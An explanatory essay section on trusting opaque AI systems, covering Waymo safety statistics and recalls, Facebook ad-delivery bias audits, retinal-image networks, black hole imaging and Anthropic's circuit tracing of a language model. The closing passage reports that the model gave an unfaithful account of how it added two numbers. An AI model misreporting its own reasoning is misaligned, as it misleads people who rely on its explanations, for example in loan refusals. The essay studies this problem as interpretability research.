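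Without the last step, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted in this way.

According to Quartz, the main criticisms are that the cars drive only on city streets Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the data include few serious crashes and come mostly from Waymo or its partners. The benchmark covers human drivers on similar streets, so the comparison is reasonable there, but it provides no evidence about snow or country roads. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day. The average human driver is a low standard too, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

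Little of the difference is due to Waymo's cars being newer. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, partly addresses the criticism about who supplies the data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

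In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The latter covers the wider urban area, is not weighted toward the busiest streets and is not adjusted for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues were also stricter about which Waymo crashes to count, so both rates in their comparison are lower. Both analyses find that Waymo crashes less often, but exactly how much less depends on choices that experts make differently.

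Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. They found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains some of the reduction in injuries, but not the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

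In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, two researchers at the RAND Corporation asked how many would be enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case, a fleet that never kills anyone. If human drivers cause F deaths per mile, the chance that equally dangerous cars would drive n miles without a death is

(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−Fn)

To be confident at level C that the cars are safer than human drivers, we need this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

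n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's total was just below 275 million miles in June and growing by more than 4 million a week, according to Waymo (2026), so it must have passed 275 million in July. But the formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which the Waymo was empty. A second happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Waymo's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a car that was slowing to turn and letting a pedestrian cross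 when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and he died in the hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) also mentions a fatal collision, which may be one of these or a third.

Every death raises the number of miles needed to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The required distance is the one at which cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of so few deaths.

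| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

By this test Waymo has driven less than half the distance it needs. But the national death rate is a poor match for city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record on deaths is encouraging but doesn't yet settle the question. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate rate for deaths.

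The same miles provide much better evidence about injuries because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury, using Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, which is enough to estimate their rate of such crashes to within roughly 15%. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at 4 million miles a week.

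Waymo's 95% reduction is for crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its two fatal crashes are probably among the three in this category. If so, Waymo has had two fatal crashes where about six were expected, and one serious crash without a death where about 52 were expected. These numbers are too small to establish that fatal crashes fell by a smaller percentage than other serious crashes, but they are a reason not to apply the 95% figure to deaths alone.

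### The software keeps changing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the fleet as one driver whose ability stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, who defends their conclusion but points out that it assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. Waymo, however, regularly replaces its software and moves into new cities. At 4 million miles a week, it would have to keep one software version in use for well over a year to reach 275 million miles.

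A typical version is in use for far less time, which leaves less data on its safety. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and replaced it by mid-November. The fleet was driving about 15 million miles a month at the time, or about 30 million miles over those two months. Even if this release had been twice as likely as usual to cause a serious crash, there would still have been about a 50% chance of it having no serious crashes over that distance.

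Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It defends this by noting that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic brakes from several manufacturers, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's process for developing and testing software has produced safe cars so far. To conclude that next month's release will be safe, we also have to assume that the process will catch any new fault before the release reaches the road.

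### The cars that passed school buses

The release from autumn 2025 did have a new fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too soon. The company explained why in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), two parts of the software had interacted badly:

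1. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, past the stop arm.

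Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause while analyzing the increase. They installed a correction on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, and in December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

To find this cause, the engineers needed records of what the cars had done and what the software had calculated along the way. The recall report mentions no analysis of the inside of a neural network, and its explanation does not require one. The software's division into parts with meaningful outputs, such as whether the car was blocking a priority vehicle, helped the engineers. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, they would have had no such output to look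 up. They could still have replayed the scene with small changes, but they would have had to guess which changes to try.

Rudin and colleagues object to driverless cars whose crashes can't be explained. In this case Waymo could give a reason, even though nobody could follow the whole system. But the reason was incomplete, because cars with the corrected software kept passing school buses.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Better insight into the network would not have helped, because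 a person made the mistake that set the car moving. Investigators could find that mistake because they had video of the street and a record of the exchange.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a Waymo passes a stopped school bus or compare that rate with the rate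 for human drivers. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and in the January incident five other vehicles passed the same bus.

None of this affects Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. A fault can be dangerous for months before it causes an injury, and with enough cars on the road it can recur wherever the same situation arises. Counting near misses and traffic violations would reveal such faults sooner than counting crashes. A rise in violations led Waymo's engineers to this fault.

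### Other harms outside the crash rate

The rates also leave out some crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which supports the company's claim that its cars drive well. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

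In the most dramatic case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to drive on, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's benchmark comparison excludes the crash. This rule is reasonable because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit, but it favors a driver whose typical mistake is to stop where others don't expect it.

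Crash rates also omit delays that driverless cars cause other people. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

Failures that affect many cars at once make crash statistics less reliable, because the confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Years of good results from individual cars would have given little warning. Engineers have to look for shared causes, such as a server that every car depends on, and they can do that without understanding the cars' neural networks.

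### What regulators ask for

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve driverless software before it goes on the road. Federal rules mostly require explanations after a failure, when a company that recalls vehicles must describe the defect and how it was discovered. Waymo also prepares a "safety case" for its software, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the risk is acceptable. The safety case explains why the company trusts the system, but it does not have to explain how the networks reach their decisions.

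Regulators need the figures to calculate crash rates if they are to accept them in place of such an account. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash per mile. Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost everything important from its crash reports, including the description of what happened. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require standardized monthly mileage reports. Until it does, the case for accepting a black box based on its crash record applies to Waymo but not to driverless cars in general.

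Aviation regulators require much more before an aircraft flies. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, and the code back to a requirement. They must also show through testing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. A neural network cannot easily meet this standard, because no group of its millions of learned numbers corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for a school bus".

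The difference between cars and aircraft makes sense because aircraft have to be much safer. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft is allowed about once in a billion flight hours. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Human drivers, at 25 miles per hour, cause about 270 deaths in a billion hours, so a car company can collect useful evidence within a few years. Aviation authorities have to rely more on how developers designed and checked the software.

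Code can be unsafe even when engineers can trace it line by line. The flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 largely did what its designers had specified, but their design allowed a single faulty sensor to make it push the plane's nose down.

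## Advertising and retinal photographs: cheap errors and new hypotheses

Aviation authorities check software closely because one failure can kill hundreds of people. Targeted advertising is at the other extreme. It is the usual example of Holm's simplest case for using a black box, which is that errors do little harm. If a website shows someone an advertisement for shoes she doesn't want, she scrolls past it and the seller loses a fraction of a cent. But the same systems also choose who sees advertisements for jobs and homes.

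### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a budget and an audience, such as all adults in one state. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement by holding an auction each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen. The winner depends partly on the bids and partly on how machine-learning models predict that person will respond. Advertisers cannot inspect these models.

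In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether this step favors some groups when the advertiser has not asked for it. They spent just over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. In one experiment they advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, to the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. The advertisements therefore faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled their content.

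Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an advertisement but not their race. To estimate race, the team used North Carolina's voter records, which list race and address. It chose only white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and only Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. The team could then estimate how many viewers were Black from Facebook's report of where people saw each advertisement.

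Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. In a similar test of housing advertisements, the estimated share of white viewers ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

To investigate the cause, the team made photographs of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all American users, the invisible male pictures still reached an audience of nearly 60% men, and the invisible female ones about 45%, much like the visible versions. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

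The advertiser's budget also affected who saw the advertisement. The same advertisement reached an audience of more than 55% men on very low budgets and less than 45% men on high ones, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. Even a perfect explanation of Facebook's prediction models would not have revealed the effect of other companies' bids.

### The costs nobody counted

Holm weighed the cost of a bad advertisement from the seller's point of view. The seller can count the people who saw an advertisement and ignored it. But if a woman who would have applied for the lumber job never sees it, the data contain no record of the missed application. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, but those applicants know they were refused.

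She can't easily find out what she is missing, either. A woman can pick up a magazine aimed at men and read its job advertisements, but Ali and colleagues point out that Facebook users have no comparable way to see what Facebook shows other people. The employer may be just as unaware, since it asked for an audience of both sexes.

Nobody knows how many people have missed a job or a home this way. The experiment covered only the team's own advertisements, and a skewed audience is not always illegal or even harmful. Few people would mind if an advertisement for cosmetics went mostly to women. Holm's argument therefore still works for shoes and cosmetics, but it is much weaker for housing, jobs and credit, where American law prohibits discrimination in advertising and the people harmed do not appear in the seller's figures. Holm did warn that bias can hide harm, and here it did so in advertising,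 the use she considered safest.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the American government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled the case the same day. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw these advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to build a system to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more closely resemble the audience the advertiser had chosen.

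The settlement measures the gap, which it calls variance, like this:

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivered share |

The sum runs over groups such as men and women. A group's delivered share is its share of the times Facebook showed this advertisement. Its eligible share is its share of all the advertisements that people in the chosen audience saw in the previous 30 days. If men's eligible share is 50% and their delivered share is 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%.

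Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta's Variance Reduction System works:

1. The advertiser labels its advertisement as housing, employment or credit.
2. Once the advertisement is running, Meta repeatedly measures its variance. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates their race from surname and zip code.
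3. When a new viewer comes along, a machine-learning module raises or lowers the advertisement's bid. The aim is to win more auctions for groups that have seen too little of it and fewer for groups that have seen too much.

The module receives only a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, not the viewer's sex or race. Advertisers cannot see what the module does to their bids, so part of Meta's correction to an opaque system is also opaque.

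The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing advertisements and for estimated race in 81.0%. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks the results, found that Meta had complied. But Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, and Imana and colleagues note that it has little means of verifying them.

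### Testing the remedy

Imana and colleagues therefore ran their own test. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labeled one in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. None was actually for housing, because Meta could have rejected the unlabeled copy. They used six advertisements, including one for a hair product that they expected to reach mostly Black women and one for golf that they expected to reach mostly white men.

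The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the team did not know Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the results with the system on, which were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Still, the system made advertisements for very different products reach similar audiences.

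Imana and colleagues found that the system also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the audience became more equal while both groups saw less of the advertisement.

The settlement's measure counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives large and small advertisements equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta does this. They also tried a simpler method, which splits the advertiser's budget, and found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at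 a lower cost. That result supports the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman, who told ProPublica that eliminating the bias had never been a question of feasibility.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it has no legal targets to meet. The hair advertisement's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the team labeled it as housing, 55% to 60% Black when they labeled it as employment or credit, and 60% to 65% Black when they left it unlabeled. This was a small test of one product, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered more than the technology.

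The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta is now free to decide how strictly to correct housing advertisements too. Regulators in Europe have turned to job advertisements. Dotto, writing for CNN, reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and stopped it from showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. France's rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination that October, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

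None of the researchers saw inside Meta's models. In the Dutch case, tests by the campaign group Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor of algorithms, argues that an audit needs only this kind of outside testing. An auditor has to find out whether a system harms people, and whoever repairs the system has to find the faulty part. The advertising cases support this argument, but auditors also need good data on results. Ali's team could measure race only because Facebook reported where people saw each advertisement, and the team could study only advertisements it had paid for. Meta could make such audits much more informative by publishing data on who sees real job and housing advertisements, without explaining its models.

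### What the network saw in the eye

Holm's third use for a black box was to prompt new research, and her example came from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, and its estimates were off by an average of about three years for age and 11 mmHg for systolic blood pressure.

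The network also predicted who would have a heart attack or other major cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. This result is less striking because age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking together gave an AUC of 0.72, and adding the photograph raised it only to 0.73. The network probably detected mostly risks that a doctor could already measure.

Predicting sex is useless in itself, since patients can state it, but it would be interesting to know which features of the image the network used. Poplin's team made saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula at the center of the retina. Those are nearly all the main landmarks in the picture, so the maps did little to narrow down the features.

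Later studies got further by measuring features of the eye. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex of Individuals* (Yamashita et al., 2020) measured features such as color and the angles of blood vessels in 112 young adults, and a logistic regression on these features predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021) reported that a network was right about 85% of the time for eyes with a healthy fovea, the center of the macula, but only 69% of the time when the fovea was diseased. This suggests that the fovea carries part of the signal, though disease may also make the whole photograph harder to classify.

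The most careful test is *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari and colleagues (2023). They trained a network to recognize sex from retinal photographs, studied saliency maps and similar pictures, and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes might differ. Nine of the 14 showed a significant difference in a separate set of photographs, and five of those differences appeared again in another new set. In the upper part of the retina nearest the temple, men's blood vessels were longer, branched more, had more junctions and covered more of the surface. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. Eye doctors who had performed at chance did significantly better after learning these signs.

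The explanation partly held up. Most of the 14 guesses failed, and the four vessel findings overlap so much that they may amount to one. Nobody has shown that the known differences account for all of the network's accuracy, or why they exist. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, which changes how much of the retina a camera captures, so some of the differences could come from optics.

### Prediction and understanding

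Even a complete account of how the network recognized men's eyes would be only a list of visual patterns. Biologists would still have to find out what produces those patterns, and so why men's and women's eyes differ. Interpretability alone would therefore not satisfy the many scientists who would object to a network that only predicts, because they think the point of science is to find out why things happen.

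*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's related argument that understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, not by the model's complexity. The retinal research fits this argument well, because Delavari's team learned something about eyes without fully understanding its network, by testing its guesses on new photographs. The saliency maps did not have to be faithful, since a guess from a bad map would probably fail the test. The objection is a good reason not to stop at the prediction, but meeting it does not require an interpretable network.

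### Outputs that anyone can check

Some outputs need no explanation because people can check each one directly. The clearest case is a computer-checked proof, such as the one in *The Attribution Impossibility*, the 2026 paper on ranking features. A reader can accept such a proof without asking how it was found, even if an AI system found it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is why experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

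Laboratory tests can also catch errors in protein design. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (2025), Vázquez Torres and colleagues used a neural network to design proteins that would stick to snake venom toxins. They made the proteins, used X-rays to confirm that their structures closely matched the designs, and showed that some protected mice from a lethal dose. They could run these tests without knowing why the network proposed those shapes. If many designs had failed, the team would have wasted laboratory time, but the tests would have caught the failures. The tests justify confidence only in what they measured, so a treatment for people would still need clinical trials.

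Checking what a system finds does not reveal what it missed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a search for asteroid trails in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. A network trained on 1,488 trails marked by volunteers picked out another 2,487 possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The only harm from the 786 rejected candidates was the time spent checking them. But to estimate how many trails the network missed, someone would have to search a sample of the pictures it did not flag, much as someone had to look for the people who never saw a job advertisement.

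### When there is little to check against

Pictures of black holes are much harder to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they collect only scattered pieces of the information needed for an image, so many images fit the data. Algorithms fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. Nobody can compare the result with the real object, so astronomers compare the results of several methods. They trust the ring in the picture of the black hole M87* because the methods agree on it, but not the positions of the bright spots on the ring, which vary from method to method.

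A newer method, PRIMO, produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the earlier one. It learned from 30,720 simulated pictures which fine details tend to accompany coarse ones, and it uses those patterns to add detail that the telescopes could not resolve. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* concludes that this extra detail is not reliable, because no independent method can confirm it. The simulations also used a mass for the black hole that came partly from the earlier image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems.

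PRIMO's algorithm is fairly easy to follow, and it is not a deep network. But scientists have no way to check whether the simulations are right. No single simulation of the black hole at the center of our galaxy matches all 11 facts that astronomers have drawn from observations, and they cannot tell which assumption causes the mismatch. In PRIMO's favor, a version trained on random blobs instead of black holes could still reconstruct test images, though less efficiently. Its developers also published a version of the M87* image blurred to the telescope's real resolution.

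*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers could use a black box for repeated observations of the same black holes at the same resolution, provided that the training data are varied, the astronomers track possible biases and the method has passed tests against known results. Under those conditions, the paper finds little need for interpretability. At finer resolutions, it recommends trusting a black box only where independent methods agree with it. Astronomers have proposed adding a telescope in orbit, which would resolve finer features and could show whether the detail PRIMO added to the image of M87* is real.

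## A language model's answer: tracing how a deep network decides

The developer of a language model can read every number inside it, but there are billions of these numbers and hardly any of them means anything by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has compared the goal of interpretability research to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

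Researchers tested Waymo's cars and Transpara without tracing how the networks inside them reach decisions. They have a stronger reason to look inside a language model, because it handles so many kinds of request that nobody can count its errors on all of them. In March 2025 Anthropic published a detailed attempt to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses it to study how the model answers questions, adds numbers and writes rhymes.

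### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, so the list for "she" can include information about the woman the word refers to. A block of neurons then processes each token's list separately. A neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

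Most neurons in such a network respond to several unrelated things, so collecting the texts that make a neuron respond and looking for what they have in common usually doesn't reveal what it does. The leading explanation for this mixing, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

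Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a model uses them for three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text that involves rhyme at strength 2 sets neuron 1 to −1 and neuron 2 to 1.73. Neuron 1 alone is not enough to tell whether the text is about rhyme or arithmetic, but the two values together are. The arrangement works because few texts involve many concepts at once. If all three concepts were present at equal strength, both neurons would be at zero and the information would be lost.

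### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this packing. It is trained to rewrite a larger network's activity as a few features from a large dictionary. Here, "feature" means a pattern of activity inside the larger network that stands for something, such as Texas, rather than an input such as age or income.

1. Encode. The autoencoder takes the list of activity x and calculates a strength for every feature in its dictionary: f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
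2. Keep few features active. Training pushes most of the strengths in f to zero.
3. Decode. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's pattern and adds up the results, to get a copy of the original activity: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. The patterns for Texas, rhyme and arithmetic add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 produce the same activity as strengths of 0, 2 and 0. The reconstruction error is zero for both sets, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favors the second, which uses only rhyme.

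The autoencoder finds features without being given a list of concepts, and researchers label each feature afterwards by reading texts that activate it. A larger penalty λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the copy worse.

### From features to causes

A sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents Texas at some point, but not how it got there or what it does next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as a block of neurons and learns to produce the block's output, so its features can replace the neurons in the calculation. In their version, each feature reads the activity at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

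a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the activity that enters layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of the features there, and ŷ^ℓ is the attempt to match y^ℓ, the real output of the neurons. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The training loss again adds a reconstruction error, Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖², to a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

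where w_i stands for all of feature i's output weights and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

To explain one answer, the researchers build a diagram called an attribution graph:

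1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activity.
2. They replace the neurons with transcoder features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. They freeze attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the original run.
4. They draw an arrow from each feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's value is the strength of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection.
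5. They delete the parts with little influence on the answer. This removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes but only about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains.
6. They label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.

With attention frozen, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose "say Austin" receives 2 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from an error node. Then "Texas" accounts for half of the input, and the eighth that comes from the error node is unexplained. A patient's score in the additive pneumonia model can be read in much the same way, but that model's curves apply to every patient, while an attribution graph describes a single prompt.

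### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together activated the "say Austin" features. A weaker shortcut also ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

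This graph describes the substitute built from the transcoder, and the substitute might reach the same answer differently from Haiku. The researchers therefore changed the activity in Haiku itself and watched what it wrote.

| Change to the model's activity | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model continues with something other than a capital |
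| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with these is the most persuasive test, because it would not have produced Sacramento if the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin. The method resembles the counterfactuals that a lender can offer, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step instead of an input. It is also stricter than the saliency-map tests, because the graph had to predict a particular new answer.

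When the researchers swapped in features for places that are not American states, they had to activate them much more strongly than usual to get the model to answer for those places. Activations this far outside the normal range may make the network behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

### Adding 36 and 59

The model's method for addition is stranger. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95.

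Changing the features mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. The graph describes the main steps correctly but doesn't account for everything the model does.

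Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two sets of features as before and no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

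The model's reply was a post-hoc explanation, and it was unfaithful even though the sum was right. A wrong account of how a computer added two numbers harms nobody, but the same problem could arise in loan decisions. If a bank used a language model to assess applications and asked it why it had refused someone, the model could give a similarly fluent but wrong explanation. The bank would have to check that explanation before putting it in a refusal notice.

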